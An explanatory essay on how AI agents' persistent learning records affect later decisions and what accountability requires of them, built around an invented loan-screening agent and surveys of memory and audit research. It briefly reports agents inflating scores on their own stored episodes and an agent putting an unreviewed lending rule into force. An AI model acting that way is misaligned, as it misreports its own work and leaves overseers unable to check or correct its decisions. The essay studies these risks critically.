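# Learning records that persist across sessions, and accountability for AI decisions

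## Learning records and what accountability requires of them

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software, such as by querying a database, sending a message, or approving or refusing a request. The software around the model, called the harness, runs the model, calls tools for it and usually writes its log. An agent works in sessions, each of which is one continuous run. After a session, the harness clears the working context (the text the model has in front of it) unless something saves part of it.

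Many agents now save part of it in learning records, which are durable entries about past decisions, their outcomes, or lessons the agent drew from them. The entries are kept in a database or files, called the store, which the agent reads in later sessions. People also read the store, often months later, to find out why the agent decided as it did, and they need different things from the entries than the agent does.

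### Why a saved past changes the problem

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, calls the usual agent design episodic. The agent receives a task, reasons, calls tools, acts and resets. Checking such an agent is fairly simple because nothing carries over between episodes. A reviewer can check that the prompt is clean and that the agent had permission for every tool call, without having to check whether something stored in an earlier session has since become wrong.

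Learning records that persist across sessions can cause problems that filtering the current prompt does not fix, because the fault is already in the stored records. A saved credential can keep granting access after the user meant it to expire. A procedure that worked once can run again in a situation it no longer fits. An old summary can outrank newer evidence only because the retrieval step scores it higher.

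Ding and colleagues call an agent "always-on" if the state it keeps affects its later actions, whether or not it runs continuously. An agent that wakes once a day can qualify, while one that runs around the clock but wipes its state between requests is episodic. Where the kept state has real consequences, they add an obligation they call temporal accountability. Such a system needs a record of what information it held at each point and why it acted, and there must be a way to find and repair state that later proves bad. Of the 435 works, 269 deal with retrieving state and 200 with writing it, but only 88 touch on auditing and 27 offer any form of rollback, meaning a way to undo the influence of a faulty record, including the decisions it affected.

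One could defend this as sensible triage, since most of what an agent stores is disposable and a wrong formatting preference needs to be overwritten, not investigated. Ding and colleagues accept this for short-lived state and limit their claim to state that is both retained and consequential. The dispute is then about how many deployed agents keep such state, though an agent that decides who gets a loan plainly does.

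### An invented lender

In an invented example, such an agent screens personal loan applications for a lender. Of its first 20 loans to people with under six months in their current job, 3 end in default. On 1 February 2026, the agent stores a lesson, L, to decline such applicants. By August, it has made 12,000 more decisions, and an applicant it declined complains.

If the agent had reset after every session, those 3 defaults could have affected her application only if a person had changed the model, the prompt or the credit policy. That change would have had an author and probably a sign-off, but L had neither. The lender's working credit policy changed on 1 February, and possibly nobody at the lender knew. The evidence was also weak. Three defaults in 20 is 15 per cent, but the exact 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 3 to 38 per cent.

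### Decision records, outcome records and lessons

A decision record contains what the system decided, on what inputs, and under which configuration and authority. For the applicant who complained, the (invented) entry might look like this:

```
id:            D-11204
type:          decision
time:          2026-07-14 10:42
actor:         loan-screening agent
inputs:        application A-11204 (4 months in current job); lesson L
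configuration: model build 7, screening prompt 3
authority:     automated screening under the lender's credit policy
decision:      decline
```

An outcome record contains what happened after a decision, and somebody or something adds it once the result is known. This one belongs to one of the 3 defaults:

```
id:            O-0131
type:          outcome
time:          2026-01-19 09:00
actor:         loan-servicing system
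about:         decision D-0131 (approve; 5 months in current job)
outcome:       default
```

A lesson is a rule, summary or skill that the system infers from past records and stores for reuse:

```
id:            L
type:          lesson
time:          2026-02-01 02:15
actor:         loan-screening agent
derived from:  outcome records of 20 loans (3 defaults)
rule:          decline applicants with under six months in current job
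```

The layout loosely follows the event format in *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026). Each entry in that format has an identifier, a type, its content, the actor that produced it, a timestamp and, if another event triggered it, a pointer to that event.

D-11204 and O-0131 report events, while L is an inference. A store that files all three as plain text loses that distinction. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of how researchers trace what agents do, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recommend that stores keep raw observations, extracted facts, inferred memories and revised memories apart, because writing to memory often transforms the content. They also recommend that each entry record its sources and every transformation since. If L lost its "derived from" line, a reader in August could examine the rule's wording but not its basis.

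L also differs from an outcome record in that it tells the agent what to do, rather than giving it information to weigh. Ding and colleagues call this property actionability and argue that the more directly an entry drives action, the stronger the guarantees it should meet before the agent may use it. Few systems label their entries by actionability, so the same retrieval step returns observations and standing instructions without distinguishing between them.

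Wang and colleagues also distinguish between a memory influencing an action and supporting it, since a false memory can cause an action without justifying it. In her complaint, the applicant in effect asks both whether L led the agent to decline her and whether L was a good reason to do so. D-11204 is relevant to the first question because L appears among the inputs. To answer the second, somebody has to look at the 20 loans.

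### Working memory and evidence

An agent that uses a store as working memory should be able to rewrite it, because otherwise it would soon be retrieving clutter. Rewriting includes merging duplicates, compressing long histories, removing stale entries and replacing crude lessons with better ones.

The same store loses its value as evidence once the agent rewrites it. Suppose that in late July the lender's agent had merged L into a broader entry, "prefer applicants with stable employment". Its screening might have improved, but by August the store would no longer contain the rule that was in force on 14 July. Nobody could work out from it what had happened to her application, even if no one had intended to hide anything. Wang and colleagues similarly distinguish the operations that make memory useful (compression, consolidation, persistence) from the information that makes it governable (lineage,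 validity, conflicts, links to what each entry influenced). Every memory system they reviewed supports writing and retrieval at least in part, but none fully supports handling conflicts between entries or verifying an entry against its evidence. The accountability they did find came mostly from separate monitoring systems and lapsed at the end of the session.

The obvious remedy is event sourcing, a software pattern in which a program appends each event to a log, never edits the log, and computes its current state by running through the events in order. Nakajima builds an agent runtime on this pattern. It treats each change to the agent's rules as an event, so a revision of L would add an entry and leave the old one in place, and anyone could rebuild the set of rules as it stood on a given day. *ESAA-Conversational* (2026), a memory design for coding agents, extends the principle to summaries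 and search indexes, which developers may derive from the log but must not treat as the source of truth. *Springdrift* (2026), another persistent runtime, loads up to 30 days of entries into fast memory at startup by default, while the underlying files keep everything, so the agent's working memory can shrink without any loss of evidence.

These are descriptions of designs. Nakajima claims no gain in task performance, and the rule in *Springdrift* against changing or deleting records covers normal operation, not tampering. An append-only log can also be missing events that the harness never recorded. An audit trail, which is a log kept in time order so that someone else can reconstruct and check events, therefore still has to pass tests of integrity (nobody has changed the entries since the system wrote them) and completeness (the log contains every event it should).

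### Accountability as a relation

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), an article about European Union governance, defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Usually the actor first informs the forum, then the two debate, and finally the forum judges. Bovens wanted a meaning narrow enough to test, because people often use "accountability" as little more than a compliment.

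Scholars had disagreed over whether the definition should include possible consequences, with some holding that reporting and debate were enough. Bovens includes them because, he argues, an actor who faces no possible consequences is merely handing out information. The relation can exist without anyone imposing a penalty, but someone must be able to attach consequences to the judgement. He prefers the looser word "consequences" to "sanctions" so that the definition covers ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot formally punish anyone but still obtain redress. Transparency alone does not meet the definition. If the lender put its whole log on a public website, it would still not owe an answer to anyone in particular.

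The applicant can ask why the agent declined her, but she cannot make the lender do anything. Her complaint turns into accountability when it reaches a body that can, such as a complaints office with power to reverse the decision, an ombudsman, a regulator or a court. Bovens notes that different forums ask for different information and apply different standards, so records that satisfy the complaints office may not satisfy a judge.

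Sources differ on who the actor is. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, treats the AI itself as the actor and finds that in too many cases people cannot question it, discuss its conduct with it or sanction it. In Wieringa's 2020 adaptation of Bovens, which *No One to Blame* (2026) uses, the actors are developers and users, who answer for the system to forums such as regulators. *Follow the Norm* (2026) adds that AI systems are not persons with moral standing, although human-like behaviour encourages users to treat them as if they were. Wieringa's version works better for the loan, because a regulator can fine the lender or order it to reconsider but can do nothing comparable to the agent. Questioning the agent is also of limited use. The session in which it declined her is over and its context is gone, so any explanation it produced in August would be a new text, composed from whatever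 the store then held. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, warn more generally against letting the system that acted also explain and validate its act.

Naming the lender leaves open which people inside it should answer. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, and says organisational conduct is often the product of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". L is close to a pure case because no employee wrote the rule. A forum can avoid the problem by holding the whole organisation responsible, or its head on behalf of everyone. Bovens thinks it is fairer to hold individuals to account in proportion to what each contributed, but somebody then has to establish who let the agent write its own lending rules and who could have looked at them.

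Bovens also writes that accountability, besides letting citizens control officials and checking abuses of power, makes organisations learn, because outsiders confront them with how they have performed. No outsider took part in the learning process that produced L. The agent read the 20 outcomes, drew the conclusion and put it into force.

### What a log contributes

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, distinguish accountability from auditing and auditability, two words people often use in its place. Auditing is the activity of reconstructing what a system did, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility. Auditability, which they break into five dimensions, is a property a system has when it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for an audit. They define accountability as the goal, reached when an auditor can determine whether the system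 complied and who was responsible.

That last definition is narrower than Bovens's. An auditor could find that L breached the lender's credit policy, name the team in charge, and file the report without anyone having to answer a question or put anything right. The applicant wants an answer and perhaps a fresh decision, so Bovens's definition is the one that matters to her. Nian and colleagues' main claim, that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, still holds up well under either definition, because a forum without evidence has to take the lender's word. But auditability doesn't guarantee accountability, since an agent can be fully auditable while nobody audits it.

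A log supplies only the material for the first of Bovens's stages, informing the forum. The entries for L show that the agent inferred a rule from 20 loans, but even at this stage a person at the lender has to argue that 20 loans were enough or concede that they were not. A legal duty to log ensures that this material exists, but it does not create the later stages of debate and judgement. Accountability takes place mainly after the fact, according to *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, so the harness has to write the record before anyone knows what the forum will ask.

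*Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes records from a system, which show how it ran, from records about it, which cover how people commissioned, built, tested and monitored it. The three samples above are all records from the system. Even a flawless agent log would not show who allowed the agent to store binding rules, which is a matter for records about the system. Chappidi and colleagues also hold that records should be relevant to the relationship in question, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the forum. Twelve thousand correct entries in a format only the vendor can read would not meet the last requirement.

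Published work on agents covers recording what they do much more fully than answering for it. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public artifacts about agent systems, 46 of them research papers, and found monitoring traces clearly visible in 37. Independent validators were clearly visible in 4, means of recovery in 2, and a way for users or affected people to contest an action in 1. They picked artifacts rich in technical detail and measured only what the artifacts disclose. The counts therefore don't show how often an appeals process is missing in practice, since a company may have one that it never describes.

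Shi and DiFranzo point out that an affected outsider may need only the action that concerned her, the authority claimed for it, the organisation responsible and a route to correction. In the applicant's case, the action and the authority claimed for it are in D-11204. The lender has to supply the other two, along with someone with the power to change the decision.

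## How stored experience changes later decisions

After the invented lender's agent stored lesson L on 1 February, it decided differently because the harness now gave it one more sentence to read. The model's parameters and the screening prompt were the same the next day.

After an agent attempts a task, the harness records the task, the agent's actions and the result. A filter selects which records to keep, and a model extracts lessons from them. When a similar task arrives, the harness retrieves some of these records or lessons for the agent to read before it acts, and the cycle repeats.

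### The loop in symbols

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, write the loop in symbols. Slightly simplified, one pass for a task τ is:

```
1. C = R(τ, M ∪ S, B)      retrieve relevant entries, up to a budget B
2. e ~ π(τ, C)             act, producing trajectory e and outcome y
3. M ← M ∪ {(τ, e, y)}     record the task, trajectory and outcome
4. A = φ(H), with H ⊆ M    distil candidate lessons A from some records H
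5. S ← U(S, A)             admit, merge or drop lessons
```

In the lender's case, τ is a loan application. M is the trajectory memory, which holds past tasks with their trajectories and outcomes, including the lender's decision and outcome records. A trajectory is the sequence of actions the agent took and what it observed after each one. S is the lesson store, which holds what a model has inferred from M, such as L. R is the retrieval step, which fills the context C from both stores. π is the agent, whose parameters stay fixed throughout. φ is the distilling step, usually another call to a language model, which is prompted to identify what to learn from the records H. U is whatever rule updates the lesson store. In practice, y may arrive months late or never, which the notation does not represent.

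Here every trajectory enters M, but many developers filter records at step 3 using an admission policy, which is a rule about which records may enter a store.

R usually selects stored tasks by their similarity to the new one. The software turns each task description into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. It then ranks the stored tasks by the cosine of the angle between their vectors and the new task's vector, a·b / (|a||b|), which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. This score measures how alike two tasks are, not whether the agent handled the earlier one well. An application from someone four months into a job will bring up other short-tenure applications, whether or not the agent's decisions on them were sound.

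*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) points out that an agent's decisions determine what it writes to memory, and what it writes shapes its later decisions. One bad entry can therefore corrupt the memory for many steps. L is harder to correct than most entries, because an applicant whom the agent declines can never repay the loan and so prove L wrong.

### How two coding agents store memory

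In Claude Code, a coding agent, the model writes notes as it works. Anthropic documents four kinds: notes about the user, the user's corrections, ongoing project work and where to find outside information. The model saves information based on whether it would be useful in a later conversation. The notes are plain text files that people can read, edit and delete. At the start of each session, the harness loads an index of them, up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, and the model opens the other files when it needs them. Retrieval depends more on the model's judgement than on a similarity score.

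According to OpenAI's *Memories*, the company's coding agent, Codex, waits until a conversation has been idle for a while before summarising it into memory. The feature is off by default. The resulting local files include durable entries and supporting evidence from earlier conversations. One setting keeps conversations that used web search or outside tools from generating memories. OpenAI advises users to keep rules that must always apply in project documentation and to treat memories as an aid to recall.

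Both companies also have a model tidy up what earlier sessions stored. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a batch job, still in research preview, for agents that Anthropic hosts. The job reads a memory store and 1 to 100 past session transcripts, then writes a new store with duplicates merged, outdated entries replaced and new insights added. It never changes the old store, so a developer can inspect the new one and discard it. In OpenAI's *Context Engineering for Personalization* (2026), a tutorial for developers, a similar job runs at the end of each session. OpenAI calls this "the most sensitive and error-prone stage" of the process because it can prune too much, promote speculative notes or introduce contradictions.

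### Four admission policies compared

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested three agents to measure how much the filter matters. EHRAgent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, AgentDriver plans a car's path, and CIC-IoT Agent classifies network attacks. The researchers gave each agent a starting memory of 100 or 180 records, ran it on 1,200 to 2,392 tasks, and varied only the rule for adding new records.

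The first rule kept the memory fixed, and the second had the agent store every run. The third, coarse rule let a language model decide whether a run was good enough to keep, and the fourth, strict rule admitted only runs that passed a check against the correct answer. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent got right.

| Admission policy | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
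| Fixed memory | 16.89 | 40.53 | 60.25 |
| Add everything | 13.04 | 32.48 | 60.00 |
| Coarse (model decides) | 31.35 | 37.03 | 60.67 |
| Strict (checked against correct answer) | 38.86 | 50.94 | 63.33 |

EHRAgent did about three times as well under strict selection as when it stored everything, with a memory less than half the size (1,012 records against 2,411). Storing everything was worse than learning nothing for all three agents, though the difference was negligible for CIC-IoT Agent. Using the model judge nearly doubled EHRAgent's accuracy compared with fixed memory, but AgentDriver did worse with the judge than with fixed memory.

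Xiong and colleagues describe the strict check as human evaluation, but they simulated it by comparing each output with the known answer. The 38.86 is therefore what an agent achieves with a nearly perfect reviewer. A loan officer doesn't know the right answer on the day of the decision, so an agent reviewed by one would probably fall between the coarse and strict rows.

Most of these results come from GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model that is far weaker than the agents in use now. The researchers repeated part of the AgentDriver work with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 and saw the same trends, but they did not retest the rule of adding everything. I do not expect the exact percentages to carry over to current models.

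### Following experience, including bad experience

Xiong and colleagues attribute the differences to a tendency they call experience-following. When a new task closely resembles one retrieved from the store, the agent's output tends to closely resemble the retrieved output. As the store grows, close matches become more common and the agent relies more on past runs, which is useful if those runs were right.

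If the past outputs in retrieved records are wrong, the result is error propagation. The agent copies a mistake from a record and the harness stores the new run, so later tasks can retrieve the mistake from two records. To isolate the effect, the researchers ran AgentDriver a second time with the same retrieved examples, but replaced the agent's own past outputs with correct ones. A gap between the two versions appeared immediately. It widened under the coarse rule and when the agent stored everything, but gradually closed under the strict rule.

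Deleting bad records afterwards helps only if the judge is good. One rule in the study deleted a record once the agent had retrieved it at least five times with poor average results. This raised EHRAgent's score from 38.89 to 42.65 per cent when the strict check was the judge, but lowered CIC-IoT Agent's from 60.67 to 53.08 per cent when the model was the judge, because the model's ratings led to good examples being deleted too.

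For the lender, experience-following means that D-11204 can by itself influence decisions about later applicants. If retrieval returns it for the next applicant who is four months into a job, the agent may copy the decline even if L is not in its context.

### Lessons drawn from luck

The agents in Xiong and colleagues' study copied whole past runs, whereas L is a rule inferred from a few outcomes, which may have been partly due to chance. Nakayashiki (2026) tested this risk on 11 models, most of them current, in *Lessons from Luck*, a study registered before the main run.

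Each of 256 invented scenarios offered two tools for a routine job, one with a recorded success rate of 80 to 93 per cent and the other of 50 to 70 per cent. In a scripted earlier run, the agent used the better tool and it failed by chance. The model wrote a lesson from that run, using the memory-writing instructions from ReasoningBank, a published system. A fresh session of the same model was then given the lesson and the full log of at least 180 runs per tool, and chose a tool for the next run.

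The fresh sessions chose the worse tool 11.6 per cent of the time when given the lesson and 0.4 per cent of the time when given an irrelevant note instead. Both groups had information about the same failure, and the lesson contained no evidence that was missing from the log. The effect was clear in six models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7, but small or absent in the five from Anthropic and OpenAI. It was about 4 percentage points when the log stated that failures were independent and about 18 when it didn't, although without that statement there is some reason to suspect a current fault.

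Changing the instructions for writing lessons helped. When Nakayashiki told the writer to judge the decision by what was known beforehand, the figure fell to 7.5 per cent. It fell to 3.1 per cent when the writer received the same instruction for successes and failures and was allowed to say that nothing needed to change. The tests used artificial choices and a single lesson read once, so they don't show how often working agents learn from luck.

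### Keeping the trajectories and discarding the lessons

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou propose a more drastic remedy called Anti-Persistence. The agent keeps every trajectory and outcome in M but leaves S empty. For each new task, it retrieves a few past trajectories, usually up to five, and either reads them directly or has a model write guidance from them. The guidance can describe action patterns that worked, lay out a plan, or warn against past mistakes. The system discards the guidance after the task.

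A selector chooses among these four options. It looks up how each one did on similar tasks, subtracts a small penalty for extra model calls, and adds a bonus of c√(log N / n), where N is the number of past attempts it consulted, n is how many of them used that option, and c sets the size of the bonus. The bonus makes the selector retry options it has rarely used.

The researchers tested the design on household tasks in a text world (ALFWorld), shopping on a simulated site (WebShop) and elementary science experiments (ScienceWorld), with three open-weight models: Llama-4-Scout, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemma-4-31B-it. Each system went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks. After each round, the researchers froze the system's memory and tested it on tasks it had not trained on.

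| What the agent keeps | Average success after ten rounds (%) |
|---|---|
| Trajectories, with temporary guidance (Anti-Persistence) | 59.9 |
| Trajectories only | 53.5 |
| Trajectories and lessons | 49.3 |
| Lessons only | 49.0 |

Anti-Persistence had the highest success rate in seven of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, and on average it needed the fewest model calls of these four designs. Both exceptions were with Gemma. On ALFWorld it reached 97.3 per cent, against 98.0 for Reflexion, an older method in which the agent writes critiques of its own failures. On ScienceWorld it reached 54.1, against 56.3 for keeping both trajectories and lessons. Neither gap is large compared with the variation between repeated runs.

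A narrower test bears more directly on whether to keep lessons. The same system wrote guidance in both versions, but one version stored it for reuse and the other discarded it. The version that discarded it scored higher in all four comparisons, by 28.0 points on ALFWorld and 12.3 on WebShop with Llama, and by 3.3 and 6.7 with Qwen, the stronger model. The benefit of discarding guidance may therefore shrink as models improve, though two models are too few to tell.

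One objection to discarding lessons is that good ones are lost too, and part of the paper's evidence supports it. On 30 tasks from another benchmark, Qwen succeeded 23 per cent of the time without stored rules, 40 per cent with correct rules written for the test, and 20 per cent with incorrect ones. Having GPT-5.5 vet each lesson before storage also raised the lessons-only design's success rate on WebShop from 38.7 to 46.0 per cent. But adding the vetted lessons to Anti-Persistence lowered its success rate from 56.0 to 44.0 per cent.

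*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found stored lessons much more useful. Lessons alone raised an agent's average score across eight test suites from 79.5 to 87.0. The system built its memory once, from runs made without any memory, and never updated it. So no lesson could shape a run that later produced another lesson, whereas this could happen repeatedly in the ten-round experiment. I suspect this difference explains much of the disagreement, although the models and most of the tasks differed too.

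Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, found that small errors in an LLM's memory compound when each update rewrites the results of the last. Forbidding the system to rewrite entries in place raised its score by 6.8. Doing that and also hiding the earlier lessons while it wrote new ones raised the score by 26.8 over the default.

### How a deleted error returns

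Suppose the invented lender deletes L in August. M still holds the decisions the agent made under L, when it declined almost every applicant with under six months in their job. A model that distils lessons from M may well produce a new lesson that the lender declines such applicants. This lesson would have a new identifier and a later date. It could also look better supported than L did, because its "derived from" line would list a long series of consistent decisions instead of 20 loans and 3 defaults.

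Wang, Panaganti and Zhou use the term "error reproduction" for cases in which a mistaken lesson shapes a trajectory, and a model later infers the same mistake from that trajectory and records it as a new lesson. This differs from error propagation, in which the agent retrieves a stored mistake and repeats it. Deleting the original lesson removes one entry from S but leaves M unchanged, along with any lessons the system has already derived from trajectories it shaped.

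They break the risk in one round of distilling into three probabilities:

- q is the chance that the records H include at least one made with a faulty lesson in the agent's context.
- α is the chance that the new lesson is faulty, given such records.
- η is the chance that the system stores the new lesson, given both of those.

The probability that a round produces and stores a faulty lesson in this way is q × α × η, so reducing any one factor to zero prevents it. The lender could make q zero by excluding exposed records from H, but only if the harness logged which lessons the agent had read before each decision. D-11204, for example, lists L among its inputs. A reviewer could make η zero by rejecting every faulty candidate.

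The argument that faulty lessons can lead to more faulty lessons is stronger than the evidence that they do. The researchers flagged a lesson as faulty if tasks that retrieved it had a success rate at least 5 percentage points lower than tasks that did not. In most of the six settings, lessons with a flagged ancestor were themselves flagged more often, by as much as 55 percentage points. But some lessons may have been flagged because they come up on harder tasks, and the paper doesn't give the group sizes. Anti-Persistence is also vulnerable, because its temporary guidance still shapes trajectories that stay in M.

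### The admission policy needs an owner

With the same model and starting memory, EHRAgent's accuracy ranged from 13 to 39 per cent depending on its admission policy. The policy can therefore matter as much as the choice of model, yet it may be a default that no one remembers choosing. A change to the policy would not be visible even in D-11204, because the configuration line lists only the model build and the screening prompt. That line should also identify the admission policy and the instructions for writing lessons.

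Setting this policy is ordinary tuning for a coding agent's notes on formatting, but at the lender it determines how much evidence is enough to start refusing a group of people. Suppose the lender had admitted a lesson only when the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval was above its usual default rate. The lower end for L is about 3 per cent, so L would have been excluded unless the usual rate was below that.

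If people new to their jobs do default more often, a lender following that rule would keep losing money until it had made enough loans to detect the pattern. With a looser rule, the lender would learn faster but would also refuse more people because of chance patterns in its records. No benchmark can settle how to weigh one against the other, so someone with authority over credit policy should choose the rule and be accountable for it.

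### Lessons that outlive their sources

Whoever owns the policy can check a lesson only if its sources still exist, and in Claude Code they may not. Anthropic says the software deletes old session transcripts after a set period but keeps the memory files until the user or the model edits or deletes them. Losing the transcript behind a note about a preferred software package does little harm, but for L it could mean losing the records of the 20 loans behind the rule.

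*From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent memory, presents it as an advantage that a refined entry becomes independent of its original trajectory, because this frees the useful logic from the noise. But a reviewer may need some of that noise to see where the inference behind the entry went wrong.

Lee and colleagues tested whether an agent performs better when it can consult the source of each lesson. Their system links each lesson to the full trajectory of the original run and a summary of why that run succeeded or failed. The agent can open either when a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another or comes from a failed run. Adding these sources to the same lessons raised the average score from 87.0 to 90.2. On tasks that the agent usually solved without memory, its failure rate fell from 6.5 to 4.5 per cent. The extra reading made each task about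 17 per cent more expensive.

They also caution that a link lets the agent check a lesson but doesn't prove the lesson is correct. A record of success or failure doesn't show which action caused the result. The 20 loan files would show that 3 borrowers defaulted, but not that short tenure was the reason.

According to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, developers can use an audit log to see which agent and session a memory came from when Anthropic hosts the agents. A reviewer can then start with that session's transcript, provided nobody has deleted it.

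Anti-Persistence leaves the opposite gap. It keeps the trajectories but discards the guidance that the agent read before acting, and that guidance may have changed a decision. If the lender had used this design, M might contain the applicant's file and the decline, but not the guidance the agent read in between. The lender could close the gap by copying each piece of guidance into an audit trail that the agent cannot retrieve from.

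## Attaching outcomes to decisions

Lesson L is based on 20 loan outcomes. Each outcome reached the invented lender's store from a separate loan-servicing system after the session that approved the loan had ended. Software then had to match it to the right decision. If the match is missing, premature or wrong, the agent learns from bad evidence and a later reader cannot tell how the decision turned out.

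### Linking a result to a decision

The harness usually gives every run a trace ID, and whoever learns the result attaches it to that ID. In Microsoft's *Label during development*, a guide for developers who grade their agents' runs, each grade has a value, a rationale and a named source, such as an employee's email address or the model that acted as judge. MLflow, the open-source logging tool whose format the guide uses, also lets developers attach the correct answer to a run. If they don't name a source, MLflow marks the answer as human, so an answer produced by a script can be mistaken for a person's judgement.

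A loan outcome also needs a stated measure and a rule for revising it, because it arrives late and can change. Here is O-0131 again, with (invented) fields added for both:

```
id:            O-0131
type:          outcome
time:          2026-01-19 09:00
actor:         loan-servicing system
about:         decision D-0131 (approve; 5 months in current job)
measure:       more than 90 days past due
outcome:       default
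replaces:      nothing
```

The credit-scoring examples in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026) use the same 90-day definition of default. If the borrower pays the arrears in March, the servicing system should add a second outcome record that points back to O-0131 and leave the first in place. Overwriting the first would hide the evidence the agent had when it wrote L. The revision could also change the conclusion, because without that default the count behind L would be 2 in 20, which is not above the lender's cut-off of 10 per cent (also invented).

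The remaining requirement is a waiting period before anyone counts an outcome. *SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026) builds one into an agent that screens payments, and tests the agent by replaying nine weeks of data from Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. The agent's rules change weekly, but each update can use only outcomes from at least two weekly cycles earlier, because fraud labels become reliable only after customers dispute charges or investigators finish their work. The harness enforces the wait, so the model cannot override it.

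Judging loans before their outcomes are known can bias a lender's record in either direction. Recent approvals will look too good if the lender counts every loan not yet in default as a success. They will look too bad if it counts only closed loans, because a default can close a loan years before full repayment would. *Hidden Tails* (2026), a statistical study of lending risk, avoids both errors by using data through 2018 on loans that the lending platform LendingClub issued in 2012. It includes only loans that borrowers had fully repaid or defaulted on.

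### While the outcome is still unknown

*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) calls the time between a decision and its outcome the blind period. It lasts days or weeks for card fraud, months to years for insurance claims, and sometimes years for clinical predictions. A loan the invented lender approved after early May cannot be 90 days overdue by early August. If the agent worked at an even pace, about half of its 12,000 decisions since February could not yet have led to a recorded default, even if they were bad.

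An alarm based on outcomes is useless if the outcomes arrive too late. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated a mental-health classifier with an alarm set to go off when the model's precision fell by more than 5 per cent. The alarm went off shortly after the model began to deteriorate when outcomes were available instantly, but it never went off during the simulation when they took months to years to arrive, as is realistic in that field.

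Many organisations monitor the inputs instead, expecting a model to perform worse when its cases start to look different. Solozobov tested this on about 590,000 card transactions with simulated blind periods of 30 to 180 days. A combination of input signals detected every change in the mix of transactions, but none of the cases where the transactions looked the same and the relation between their features and fraud had changed. The lender's input monitoring would likewise miss a rise in defaults among short-tenure applicants if their applications looked the same as before.

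It is also hard to tell a late outcome from one that will never arrive. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) points out that when an outside process supplies the outcomes, a system has no indication that one is coming until it arrives. A store should therefore give each decision an outcome status, such as pending, final or unobservable. The outcome of D-11204 is unobservable because the lender declined the applicant, so she has no loan to repay. If the field is blank, a later reader may see no bad outcome and assume the decision was a success.

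*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 academic and industry sources. Of these, 15 report outcomes that arrive late, never arrive or disappear because someone acted on the prediction. The review contains much less evidence on how well people handle these problems. Of the 78 sources that present a monitoring method or tool, 45 give no formal evaluation and only 9 evaluate it in live use.

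### Measures that stand in for the outcome

A lender that cannot wait for repayment, or wants to know about harm to applicants, might count complaints, but these are likely to miss many errors. The applicants turned away because of L do not know that L exists, and most people who are refused a loan have little reason to suspect an error. One complaint by August is therefore poor evidence that the agent treated everyone else well. Clicks are a similarly weak measure of whether a recommendation helped someone, because people also click on things they regret.

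The decision can also affect the recorded outcome. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), a framework for such proxies, notes that past decisions affect both the outcome people care about and the recorded proxy, although many predictive methods assume they affect neither. Suppose the lender gave short-tenure borrowers smaller loans. Fewer might default, and the records would then reflect loan size as well as the borrowers' reliability.

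Even the real outcome is an imperfect measure of the decision. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) makes the basic objection that a result usually depends on events outside the decision-maker's control. Approving the loan behind O-0131 may have been right given what the agent knew. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) propose that a decision record include what happened afterwards, but that reviewers judge the decision by whether its makers disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered warnings. They warn that judging by results rewards a surgeon who lowers his death rate by refusing very sick patients. L lowers the lender's default rate in the same way if the applicants it excludes would have defaulted more often than the rest, which nobody at the lender has established.

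### When the system grades itself

When no outside result arrives soon, developers often have a model grade the run. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a medical imaging system that uses a language model to extract diagnoses from radiology reports and compares them with an imaging model's predictions. The reports come from outside the imaging model, but the review cautions that the extracted diagnoses can also be wrong, so someone has to check the language model as well as the imaging model.

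An agent that grades its own runs lacks even that independence. Nakayashiki cites a 2026 study by Asadolahi and colleagues in which agents scored their own stored episodes, gave wrong ones inflated scores and then reused those episodes. The experiments on admission policies showed that storing badly graded runs can do a lot of harm.

Self-grading can be harder to recognise in credit. *AI-BAAM* (2025), a credit-scoring design for small Malaysian businesses, checked rejected applicants against a scorecard learned from approved ones. None scored as low risk, and the paper concludes that the rejections reflected genuine credit risk. That conclusion is too strong because the scorecard had no repayment data on rejected applicants. Their poor scores show that they differ from approved borrowers who repaid, not that they would have defaulted.

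### Outcomes that a decision prevents

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*. Labels are known outcomes, and they are selective when earlier decisions determined which outcomes anyone could observe. In the main example, bail, a court learns whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge released the defendant, and judges do not release people at random. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) met the same obstacle in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* when they asked whether an algorithm could make better bail decisions than judges, because the judges' decisions had generated the data.

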